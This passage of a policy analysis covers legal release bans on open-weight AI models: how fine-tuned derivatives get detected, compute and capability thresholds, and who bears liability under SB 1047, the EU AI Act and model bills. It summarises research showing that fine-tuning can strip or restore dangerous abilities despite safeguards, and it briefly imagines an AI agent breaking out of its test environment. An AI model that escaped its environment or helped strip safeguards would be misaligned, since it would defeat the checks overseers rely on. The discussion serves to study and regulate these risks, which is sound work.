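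Checking each upload against many possible parents raises the chance of a false match. Bin Adil and Aamir's database holds 37 base models. If each comparison had a 1 per cent false-match rate and errors were independent, an unrelated upload would have a 31 per cent chance of matching at least one of them. Small benchmarks can't show that a test is accurate enough. A test with no false matches in 107 attempts could still have a true false-match rate of almost 3 per cent, and it would take about 3,000 attempts without a false match to show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

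One way to make the problem more manageable is to screen only uploads large enough to matter. A model with a billion parameters would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 1e24 FLOP, so screening for a compute ban can skip nearly all models of that size, except those cut down from much larger ones. If that leaves 2,000 of the 100,000 uploads, a 1 per cent error rate produces about 20 false flags.

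The other option is to follow the screen with a test that gives exact p-values. At a cut-off of one in a million, 100,000 unrelated models would be expected to produce 0.1 false flags, and the related pairs in Zhu and colleagues' study had p-values far below that cut-off. The test limits only false flags that arise by chance. A low p-value could still result from a mislabelled file or a shared ancestor, and the p-values aren't valid if the models don't fit the test's assumptions.

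### Who should have to prove what

A flag from a screening test justifies questioning the publisher, but not a fine or a permanent removal. Since most flags may be wrong, a rule that made every flagged publisher prove its innocence would mostly burden publishers who had done nothing wrong. The regulator should have to prove descent first, using a second test that relies on different evidence, and publish the method and the scores of unrelated models so that others can repeat the test. The Solar dispute would probably have ended sooner if Ko had compared a few unrelated models before posting.

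Once the regulator has proved descent, it is fair to make the publisher account for the compute. The regulator can estimate only roughly from the weights how much further training a model has had. In one family of small models, Spanner's squared distance closely tracked the amount of training remaining, but the measure flattens after long runs and doesn't convert into FLOP. Anyone who has run 2e23 FLOP of training should have logs or at least a bill for the chips. If B produces neither, the regulator could reasonably use its own estimate.

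If a model's weights strongly suggest that it descends from another model, a publisher who claims to have trained it from scratch should be able to respond with logs and early checkpoints, as Upstage did. Missing records shouldn't count as proof of descent by themselves, because a small team may have deleted old checkpoints to save space. But they can reasonably count against a publisher whose model's weights match another's more closely than chance could plausibly explain.

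Someone who alleges distillation should bear a heavier burden of proof, because no test of weights can support the claim and models can give similar answers for innocent reasons. The accuser should have to produce account records and evidence linking the collected answers to the model in question. Few regulators will be able to do this when the publisher is in another country and won't cooperate, so a ban that depended on identifying the teacher model would rarely succeed.

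## Applying the ban to the publisher of the derivative

The simplest release ban would forbid anyone from publishing the weights of a model above the threshold, whatever its origins. In the running example, B would break the ban by uploading the derivative.

B acted last, and without B's upload the public would have only A's lawful model. B chose the training data, so it knows whether it was teaching the model Icelandic or hacking, and it can test the finished model before anyone else sees it. A knows none of this when it releases the base model. The European Commission accepts this reasoning for very large modifications of the most capable models, because it thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how those modifications will change the risk.

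Economists often argue for placing a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg use this principle in *The regulation of fine-tuning* to defend duties on original developers, since one company can add a safeguard at the source more cheaply than a thousand can add it later. Their argument is convincing when the danger is already present in the base model, but less so when it comes from B's training, because A would have to guess at every possible modification, while B has only one model to check.

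### Existing wording that covers the publisher

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, has drafted a model federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It defines anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its weights, as "a developer of that fine-tuned model". B would therefore be a developer regardless of how much compute it used. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* quotes similar wording from the definition of "development" in GAAIA, a 2026 federal draft.

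B would have few duties under Ball's statute. Only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years must publish a safety framework. In *Be It Enacted*, Ball relies on the common law, the rules that courts develop case by case, to address harm that has already happened. A court would consider whether anyone had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the situation that caused the harm. B has neither over a copy on a stranger's computer. A release ban avoids this problem because it forbids the upload, which B fully controlled.

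Ball would probably dislike this use of the definition. He and two co-authors have proposed a bill to stop states from adopting "de-facto bans on open research and publishing", according to *Making SB 1047 Illegal*.

The definition also leaves out some people who release models. It covers people who modify weights, and otherwise only someone who both sets the training objectives and carries out or directs the training or release. If B gave the finished file to a friend to upload, the friend would not be a developer. A ban should cover the person who uploads the file and anyone who arranges the upload.

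In the EU, a modifier's duties depend on the category of model. Someone who modifies an ordinary general-purpose model needs a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, both limited to the data used in the modification. They also need technical documentation, unless the model is free and openly licensed. Someone who modifies a model already classed as posing systemic risk, and uses enough compute to become its provider, takes on the full duties for that category. These include notifying the Commission within two weeks, testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

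An earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines would have covered B more directly. According to Hacker and Holweg, it also treated a modifier as a provider if the base model and the modification together crossed 1e25 FLOP for the first time. In the running example scaled up tenfold, A's 8.4e24 FLOP and B's 2e24 add up to 1.04e25, which crosses that threshold. Hacker and Holweg thought this rule rightly stopped companies from avoiding the requirements by splitting development among several parties. The final guidelines omit the rule, but it is probably the best existing wording for a compute ban on publishers.

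The AI Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they are free. A release ban would have to drop that condition, because a hobbyist's upload may fall outside it and would be just as dangerous.

### When the publisher can't calculate the total

If B doesn't know how much compute A used, the obvious fix is to require A to publish the figure when it releases the model. This would take A almost no effort. Current EU law doesn't ensure it, because providers record their computing resources in documentation meant for the authorities rather than the public, and providers of free open-source models below the systemic-risk level don't have to prepare that documentation.

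A disclosure duty would work for new models from countries that adopt it, but not for older models or developers abroad. B therefore also needs a safe harbour, a set of steps that protects it from punishment if it follows them. B should be able to rely on A's published figure unless it has reason to think the figure is wrong. If there is no figure, B should have to record its own estimate.

The Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 per cent. That tolerance is reasonable for a reporting duty but too generous for a ban. If the true total was 1.04e24 FLOP, B could report 8e23 and stay within the tolerance, which is enough to hide B's entire run. A ban could allow the same uncertainty but require the estimate plus 30 per cent to stay below the threshold. With a limit of 1e24, B could then publish only if its estimate was below about 7.7e23.

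If the ban followed the Commission's guidelines, B wouldn't have to find out how much compute went into training a teacher model. The guidelines expressly exclude that compute, contrary to the law firm DLA Piper's reading. They also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access.

### What a capability test costs

Under a capability threshold, B needs test results instead of compute records. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In an automated test, software gives the model questions and practical tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In a human uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference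 between the two groups' results shows how much the model helped.

Automated tests are cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), which tests the safety of AI agents, cost $50 to $500 per model for about 1,000 runs. *EarthVerse* (2026), a harder test of scientific agents, cost $43 to $3,272 per model. These figures show roughly what an automated screen would cost, although neither test measures whether a model could help build a weapon. Testing B's 20-billion-parameter model would probably cost near the bottom of both ranges.

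Tests involving people cost much more. Suppose a trial pays 100 participants $40 an hour for 16 hours each, and five specialists spend four 40-hour weeks on red-teaming at $150 an hour. Pay alone would total $184,000, with $64,000 going to the participants and $120,000 to the specialists. Laboratory work would add to this.

The table compares these costs with the cost of training. It assumes that chips cost $2 an hour and run at the speed MIRI's researchers used for their 16-chip cluster.

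| Modification of A's model | Compute added (FLOP) | Chip cost | A $500 automated test | A $184,000 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist's small fine-tune | 1e20 | $56 | 9 times the chip cost | 3,300 times |
| Training on the data Xiaomi used | 9.3e21 | $5,200 | 10% | 35 times |
| B's run | 2e23 | $112,000 | 0.4% | 1.6 times |

The middle row is the hardest case for a capability ban. Xiaomi's training data greatly improved a small model's cybersecurity score, so a similar derivative of A's model could need serious testing. But a publisher who spent $5,200 on training won't spend $184,000 on an evaluation. If the law required one, that publisher would have to give up on releasing the model or ignore the law.

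A two-stage test would solve much of this problem. Every publisher above a modest size would run a cheap automated test in the fields the ban covers and compare the result with the base model's. Only a large improvement or a score near the threshold would lead to a full evaluation. This should work well in cybersecurity, where a rise as large as that of Xiaomi's small model would be obvious. It would work less well in biology, where automated questions are a poor measure of how much a model helps someone in a laboratory. A government institute could pay for the second stage, at least for publishers with little money.

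Hacker and Holweg suggest a first step that takes even less effort: "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. They would combine it with the Commission's one-third compute test, so that a modifier would become a provider if either showed a major change. This would catch a publisher who trained on hacking exercises, however little compute the training took. But the review relies on the publisher's honesty, and harmless-looking data can also produce harmful behaviour. The review can help decide which models to test, but a clean result shouldn't exempt a model from the automated test.

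Passing the test should protect the publisher from a fine but shouldn't make the model permanently lawful. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes evaluation methods as immature and often opaque, so someone may later find a dangerous ability that the test missed.

### Anonymous publishers and loose groups

A fine has no effect if nobody can find the publisher. The Commission has a workable approach for groups. If a consortium has a model developed and puts it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider, though in some cases it may be the consortium itself. Ten companies that jointly planned and trained modules on top of A's model would normally have a coordinator. If they didn't, the ban could apply to whoever combined the modules and uploaded the result. An AI agent's upload should count as the act of the person or company running the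 agent.

No comparable solution exists for a single anonymous account. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) suggests that some modifiers should have to register with a regulator and explain what they changed. Honest companies would register, and the regulator would learn more about the field, but someone who intends to publish a dangerous model would not. Against that publisher, the ban only gives authorities a legal basis for removing the file, and the removal depends on the platform.

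### The last small step in a chain

A drafter could exempt small contributions, such as the 5e22 FLOP that takes the fourth publisher in the chain of small modifications over the threshold. Williams and colleagues mention 10 per cent of the regulatory threshold as a possible starting point, although they would use compute as only one sign that a modifier had reason to expect an unacceptable risk. For a threshold of 1e24 FLOP, that is 1e23 FLOP. A full exemption below that level would not apply to B's run, but it would apply to every step in the chain, which could then continue indefinitely.

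More importantly here, their proposal would cover only people who modify a model that is already regulated, a limit meant to keep the rules narrow. A's model is below the threshold, so neither B nor the fourth publisher would be covered. Williams and colleagues accept that a less advanced model could become dangerous after enough improvement. A release ban has to cover that case, because it is the usual way for a lawful model to cross the threshold.

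The rules should treat the file and the penalty separately. The fourth publisher's model is over the threshold, so nobody may distribute it, and the publisher must take it down when a regulator asks. Any fine should depend on what the publisher knew or could easily have found out. If all three earlier publishers listed their compute accurately, the fourth only had to add up the numbers, and the small size of its own run is no excuse. If one of them left out a run, the fourth publisher did nothing wrong.

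### Strict liability or fault

Under strict liability, a publisher is responsible even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under a negligence rule, it is responsible only if it failed to take reasonable care. A knowledge rule is narrower still and requires proof that the publisher knew the model was over the threshold. The choice of rule changes the result for B in several situations.

| What B did before uploading | Strict liability | Negligence | Knowledge |
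|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated the correct total of 1.04e24 FLOP | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Relied on A's mistaken token count and calculated 9.8e23 | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Made no attempt to estimate A's compute | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
| Trained on hacking tasks, ran no test and crossed a capability threshold | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable |

A knowledge rule gives publishers a reason not to check a model's total compute. Colorado's SB 205 partly avoids this. According to MultiState's *States Grapple with Defining AI “Developers”*, it defines a developer to include anyone who "intentionally and substantially modifies" an AI system. On a natural reading, the publisher has to intend only the modification, not its result. B fine-tuned A's model on purpose, so not knowing the total compute would be no defence.

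Strict liability is easier to enforce and gives publishers a reason to stay well below the threshold. European product law already applies it. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 2026, a company that substantially modifies a product is treated as its manufacturer, though it isn't liable for defects outside the part it changed. The rules cover harm such as injury and damage to consumers' property, so they apply only after harm has occurred.

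To divide this kind of liability, Hacker and Holweg propose that an investigator run the base model and the modified model on the same prompts. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier is responsible. If the base model also produces it in a significant number of cases, its developer is responsible, and the two can share liability if both contributed. Open weights make the comparison easy because anyone can download both models. Under a capability ban, the same comparison would show whether B's training added the dangerous ability.

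Strict liability does little to change a publisher's behaviour when the publisher can't discover the problem. In the table's second row, B read A's page, did the arithmetic correctly and still broke the ban. A fine would only lead other publishers to avoid A's models or stop publishing. A negligence rule with a clear safe harbour would target the behaviour that publishers can change. B would have to keep A's published figures, log its own compute, run the required test and save the results. In *General-purpose AI models*, the law firm CMS already advises companies to keep a similar record of why their modifications fall below the EU's thresholds.

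The safe harbour has to depend on what B did before the upload. Ball's statute gives developers 30 days to correct minor or technical defects if they have otherwise complied in good faith. That makes sense for a missing paragraph in a safety document, but if B published a dangerous model and removed it 30 days later, people could already have made thousands of copies.

Notice from a regulator can still turn an innocent mistake into a knowing violation. Hacker and Holweg describe a 2013 German case about defamatory search suggestions, in which the Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it knew about them. If B left its model online after learning that the true total was 1.04e24, it would have no good-faith defence.

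The fairest approach is therefore to require removal without proof of fault, fine publishers who were negligent, and impose heavier penalties on those who knowingly released a forbidden model. This protects careful publishers, but it means that in some cases nobody can be punished even though a forbidden model has already spread.

### The open-source objection

Many publishers of open models fear that an unclear rule would deter harmless work. The law is already hard to interpret. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says it is "not always clear" whether the original provider, the modifier or both must comply with the AI Act after a modification. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* points out that small differences in wording can extend an American state law from a handful of frontier companies to nearly any business that meaningfully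 modifies an AI system.

If the rule covered every publisher, a $500 test for each of the more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face would cost more than $85 million in total, mostly for small adapters that pose no danger. Large companies could pay for lawyers and tests much more easily than hobbyists or new firms. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few confirmed cases in which a modified model had caused concrete harm, though they note that it is hard to prove the modification was the cause.

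The usual reply is that few models come near the threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that, by July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 1e23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by then. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

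These counts probably leave out many derivatives of large models, so the gap between a model's compute and the threshold is a better guide. A's model would reach the threshold only after 1,600 hobbyists had each added 1e20 FLOP to the previous one's work. A compute ban could therefore exempt small fine-tunes of models well below the threshold and remove nearly all uncertainty for hobbyists.

The reply is much weaker for a capability ban, because $5,200 of training in a dangerous field might be enough to cross the threshold. An exemption based only on compute would miss that derivative, while an unlimited duty to test would cover every translation model and writing assistant. A better rule would exempt small fine-tunes unless the publisher trained the model for one of the dangerous fields or advertised it for that purpose. It would still miss some models that became dangerous by accident,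 but most publishers could tell in a few minutes that it didn't apply to them.

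## Holding the original developer responsible for later versions

A rule that holds the publisher of a modified model responsible fails when the publisher is anonymous, is abroad or can't pay for the harm the model causes. The original developer is usually easier to find and has more money, and it alone controlled the model before others could change it. But it didn't make the later changes and can't undo them.

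### Where SB 1047 drew the line

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have divided responsibility according to the size of the modification. It covered models trained with more than 1e26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. According to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, some of the developer's duties also extended to "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies with added tools or software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3e25 operations.

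Under the June 2024 test, a larger fine-tuning run created a new covered model, and whoever did the training became its developer. A later amendment added a cost threshold of $10 million, so responsibility moved to the fine-tuner only if the run passed both the compute and cost thresholds. At the chip price and speed used earlier for B's run, 3e25 operations cost about $16.8 million, so the cost threshold makes no difference. If chip time fell from $2 to $1 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million, and the original developer would stay responsible for the resulting model.

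Under SB 1047, before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer also had to put reasonable safeguards in place against harm from the model and its derivatives. It couldn't release the model if there was still an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm. SB 1047 was therefore a conditional release ban, and it required developers to consider derivatives before any existed.

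A fine-tuner knew how much compute it had used, but to work out who was responsible, it also had to know whether the base was a covered model. That depended on how much compute the original developer had used and on that developer's own assessment of the cost. The dividing line could work only if developers passed this information on.

More seriously, the fine-tuning test applied only to models that were already covered. If the running example were 100 times larger, A's model would take 8.4e25 operations and B would add 2e25, for a total over 1e26. But A's model wouldn't be covered, so B's upload wouldn't be a derivative of a covered model. B's run also couldn't create a new covered model under the fine-tuning test, however large it was.

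| A's training (operations) | B's fine-tuning | Who was responsible under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| 2e26 | 1e25 | A |
| 2e26 | 4e25, costing over $10 million | B |
| 8.4e25 | 2e25 | Probably nobody |
| 8.4e25 | 4e25, costing over $10 million | Probably nobody |

A prosecutor could argue that B's upload met the main test, because its training took more than 1e26 operations in total. But the drafters wrote a separate test for fine-tuning and limited it to covered models, which suggests that they didn't mean the main test to cover fine-tuning too. The committee's summary defines a developer to include someone who fine-tunes "an existing model", without saying that the model must be covered. This broader wording doesn't help the prosecutor, because the person still has to produce a covered model.

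The fixed figure also gave odd results for larger models. It was about 30 per cent of the training compute for a model just over the threshold, close to the European Commission's one-third test, but only 3 per cent for a model trained with 1e27 operations. The larger model's original developer would have stopped being responsible after a relatively minor change.

### The argument over SB 1047

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected in Fortune in August 2024 that the bill held the original developer liable as well as the person who misused a model, even though no developer can predict every use. Many open-source developers also feared they would have to include a way to shut down every copy of their models.

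The Assembly committee called this last fear a misconception, because the shutdown duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled. This didn't answer Li's point, because the duty to put safeguards in place covered associated derivatives in general, and the committee's summary doesn't limit it to derivatives the developer controlled. A developer that published weights would have had to show that its safeguards were reasonable even though strangers could remove them.

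The bill's penalties were narrower than the debate suggested. The attorney general could seek its remedies only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. A first fine could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, and later fines could reach 30 per cent. For a model that cost $100 million on that basis, the first fine could be up to $10 million, which is small compared with the damage the bill was meant to prevent.

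In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 1047 would not have covered, for example, a modest model trained heavily in one field.

A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, criticised the bill for relying on safety plans. It argued that a developer should pay for a catastrophe whether or not the attorney general can show that the developer's plan was inadequate, because otherwise developers will focus on meeting formal requirements instead of making their systems safe.

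### The chain of development

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published two model bills in 2026 for American states to adopt. The stricter one, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), applies strict liability to frontier AI development, as the law already does to blasting or storing explosives. This liability covers only catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage.

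Every frontier AI developer in the "chain of development" is liable, including the developer of the base model, any developer that did substantial fine-tuning, and any that released the weights which made the harm possible. Liability is joint and several, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any one developer, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. If a court assigned one developer 10 per cent of a $1 billion loss and the other liable developer was bankrupt, the first could have to pay the full $1 billion.

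Under a separate clause, a frontier developer that releases a model with open weights is liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of that model, or of any model derived from it, for five years after release. If someone published a derivative four years after the original release, the original developer would be liable for such harm from the derivative for one more year.

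It is unclear how this clause fits with the rest of the bill. The general rule makes developers in the chain liable for all catastrophic harm, with no time limit and no mention of foreseeability. A court could treat the open-weight clause as a special rule that replaces the general one or as an extra ground for suing, an ambiguity that one added sentence would remove. The Institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the five-year period and the foreseeability condition as the rule for open weights, which supports the first reading.

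The larger difficulty is the bill's definition of a frontier AI developer, which covers only a person who has conducted or directed a training run above 1e26 FLOP and who develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The bill puts the number in brackets, so a state could choose another. In the scaled-up running example, neither A nor B reaches 1e26, so nobody in the chain is liable, even if the model they made between them kills hundreds of people. Lowering the number to 1e24 doesn't help in the original example, because A and B are each below that too.

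The ARCH Act counts distillation as a link in the chain, so the owner of a closed model can be liable for a student model distilled from it. Suppose D has trained a closed model above 1e26 FLOP, and B distils it without permission, publishes the student and causes a catastrophe. The bill exempts anyone who isn't a frontier developer. B isn't one, so only D is liable under the bill.

| Who has run training above 1e26 FLOP | Who is liable under the ARCH Act |
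|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody |
| A, the original developer | A, at least for foreseeable harm within five years |
| B, the publisher | B |
| D, the owner of a teacher model that B copied | D, even though D forbade the copying |

D could argue in its defence that its contribution was too remote to have caused the harm, which would exclude it from the chain, but this would be hard to show if the dangerous skill came from its model. D could also point to the Institute's summary, which describes the bill as covering only models trained with more than 1e26 FLOP. But the bill applies that figure to the developer and defines a frontier model by its abilities, so a small student model could qualify. Victims could still sue B for negligence, since the act preserves other claims, but they would have to prove fault, and B may have no money.

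A drafter could avoid this by counting distillation as a link only when the teacher model's owner agreed to it or carelessly allowed it. The compute condition should also apply to the finished model. The chain would then include whoever published a model above the compute threshold, and it could also include the base model's developer if the harm was foreseeable.

### When a change is too large to blame on the original developer

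The other bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A person can qualify as a developer either by running training above 1e26 FLOP or by developing a model that meets the bill's capability test. To pass the test, a model must handle at least two kinds of mental task and be able to cause serious harm, such as a death or severe psychological injury, without human control. This bar is low enough that A and B could both meet it at the compute levels of the original example.

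The original developer can avoid responsibility by proving that a third party made a "substantial alteration" to the model and that the alteration caused the harm. The alteration has to change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count, and neither does a modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

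For open weights, that last phrase could nearly eliminate the exception. Anyone who publishes weights knows that others will fine-tune them. If "modification" means the act of fine-tuning, A can never use the exception against B. If it means the particular change B produced, such as a large jump in hacking ability, A can use the exception when that change was a surprise. The second reading is better because the definition of a substantial alteration also concerns changes in capability and risk. But the text allows either reading, and a careful developer would have to plan for the stricter one.

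As the manufacturer, A would be liable only if the model was defective. In deciding whether it was, a court would consider whether A had tested if fine-tuning could remove the model's safeguards, provided A planned to publish the weights. A would have to keep its test records for six years, and if they were missing, the court could assume they would have counted against A. Following the best practice of the time wouldn't always protect A from liability.

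The act would take effect 90 days after enactment and cover any harm from then on, regardless of when the developer released the model. In those 90 days, a company could retest an open model and stop offering it, but couldn't recall the copies already on thousands of hard drives. Applying the act only to new releases would still give developers a reason to be careful before publishing, without making them answer for those older copies.

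### What the SAFE AI Act would reach

Liability for developers has also come up in Congress. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are preparing the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. They published an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2.

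According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Whether this rule would cover fine-tuned derivatives depends on how the act defines a developer and a model. A isn't liable for what B's upload does if the upload counts as B's model, but A could be liable for every descendant of its own model if they all count as A's.

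The claim that the act makes original developers liable for later fine-tuned versions therefore needs support from those definitions. Hashim and colleagues don't describe a rule for derivatives, and neither does *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Jacobs's office.

The word "unintended" could matter as much. Suppose B trains A's model to attack hospital computers, and a customer tells it to do so. B and the customer intended the attack, although A never wanted it. A court would have to decide whose intention counts. A rule about unintended actions fits an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment better than a model someone has deliberately retrained.

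The sponsors also want emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. An order against A could stop new downloads from A's own page but wouldn't affect B's copy, so the government would also need power over B and the hosting platform.

### Whether B can make A's release unlawful

Liability for harm differs from liability for breaking a release ban. A court can decide years after a release that the original developer should compensate victims, because the court is allocating a loss that has already happened. But under a ban, the developer needs to know on the day it publishes whether the release is legal. If someone else's later training could turn a lawful release into an offence, the original developer could be sure of complying only by never publishing.

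Under a compute ban, A shouldn't be punished when B trains a copy of A's model past the threshold, unless A arranged the work, for example by paying B to do the last part of the training. B's training doesn't change the amount of compute used to make A's model, and the model that crosses the threshold is a separate file that B published.

A capability ban is harder, because a drafter can define the forbidden capability as what the model can do as released or as what it could do after reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning. Under the second definition, A may have to hold back a model that is harmless on its own. The release is unlawful from the start if a reasonable test would have shown the danger, and nothing B does later changes whether it was lawful.

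B's result can still be evidence of whether A took enough care. Suppose the threshold is a score of 47 on a hacking test and A's model scores 6. If B spends $5,000 on a well-known kind of training and reaches 50, a regulator has good reason to ask why A didn't try it. The same score is very weak evidence about A's care if B invented a new method and spent ten times what A did. The regulator has to ask what A could have learned at the time and at what cost.

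A's duties can also change after release. Once a regulator shows A that cheap fine-tuning makes its model dangerous, A can stop offering the file and warn the platforms that host it. A ban could fairly apply if A kept distributing the file, because that would be a new decision made with new knowledge. A would still have no control over the copies already in circulation.

### What a pre-release fine-tuning test can show

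Someone will certainly modify a popular open model, given that tens of thousands of derivatives already exist, and it is well known that fine-tuning can remove safeguards. But the developer may not know how much dangerous ability the model will have after fine-tuning, and can find out only by trying it.

OpenAI did this before publishing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, the two fields in which they most feared misuse. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it as an agent on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

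They then compared the retrained models with other open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. The biology version was possibly slightly more capable than other open models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

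This is much better evidence than a test of the unmodified model, because it measures roughly what a capable and malicious fine-tuner could have achieved at the time. It is weaker as a guarantee, because OpenAI chose the training, ran the tests and had an interest in releasing the model. OpenAI also compared the results with those of other models, and both the models available for comparison and the training methods have since advanced.

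Later work by other companies can make a danger foreseeable to everyone. Xiaomi published its large cybersecurity gains with a small Qwen model in October 2026, and a developer that releases a similar model after that date could hardly claim that such gains were unforeseeable. Alibaba could make that claim more credibly because it released the base model before Xiaomi published its results.

The cost limits how much A can be expected to try. The table uses the chip price and speed from the previous section. At that price and speed, training A's model cost about $470,000.

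| Fine-tuning that A might test before release | Compute (FLOP) | Share of A's original training | Chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million tokens of specialist text | 3.6e19 | 0.004% | $20 |
| Training on the amount of data Xiaomi used | 9.3e21 | 1.1% | $5,200 |
| A run the size of B's | 2e23 | 24% | $112,000 |
| A run on the scale of Composer 2 | 2.5e24 | 300% | $1.4 million |

The tests in the first two rows are cheap enough to require of any developer whose model is near a capability threshold. Copying B's run would raise A's chip costs by about a quarter, and A would have to repeat it for each dangerous field. The test in the last row would cost three times as much as making the model. A reasonable duty would require A to spend a set testing budget, perhaps 2 or 3 per cent of the original training compute, on the best published methods in the fields that the ban covers.

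Such a test produces a dangerous model, so the developer has to store it securely or delete it. A small company may not be able to do that safely. A government institute could run the test instead, which would also deal with the conflict of interest.

As with publishers, a rule that punished developers only for dangers they knew about would discourage testing, so A should be judged by what it should have found with the required budget. A developer that did the test, kept the records and stayed below the threshold should not be punished if B later finds a better method.

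### How long safeguards last

Developers can also try to make the model harder to misuse, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

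The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of earlier methods that add safeguards after the main training. The filtering caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool.

The test used about 1.2e19 FLOP, which is large for research on safeguards but small compared with the modifications that matter to a release ban. B's run is some 16,000 times larger, and Xiaomi's supervised training used over 250 times as many tokens. Filtering can protect a model against someone with a modest budget and a collection of papers, but the results don't show that the protection would withstand a company's training run.

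Results on biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, are less encouraging. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could restore abilities that developers had tried to keep out by filtering the training data, and in some cases it quickly did. The models also showed signs of having kept useful information about the excluded subjects. A developer therefore has to test a filtered model instead of assuming that it lacks the excluded abilities.

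Filtering is also likely to work better in biology than in cybersecurity. A developer can remove papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general model, but much of what hacking requires is ordinary programming knowledge, which most customers want.

The other approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to protect the finished weights. During training, the developer simulates attempts to remove a safeguard and rewards the model for keeping it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their safeguards could survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the tests could make such safeguards look much weaker. They warned developers against making broad claims based on a few simulated attacks.

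Lawmakers shouldn't treat either method as proof that a release is safe. Both are worth requiring where they work, since they make misuse harder and may stop people with little skill. But SB 1047's duty to use "reasonable safeguards" would have been hard to interpret for open weights. If no available safeguard survives heavy fine-tuning, a court could decide that weak ones are reasonable because nothing better exists, or that the developer shouldn't have released the model. Lawmakers should specify in any ban which interpretation applies.

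### Copies that nobody can recall

The usual objection to holding the original developer responsible is that it can't control a model it has given away. A car maker can recall a car with faulty brakes, but the developer can't recall its weights. Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that AI bills too often assume that one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens later. In recent California debates, open-source developers persuaded lawmakers to correct some of these mistakes.

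The objection is decisive against duties that A would have to perform after release, such as monitoring every user or shutting down every copy, but much weaker against duties before release. At that point A knows that it will lose control, and it can still test the model or keep the weights private. The main reason for a release ban is that nobody can recall a dangerous file, so that can't also be a reason to ask for less care beforehand.

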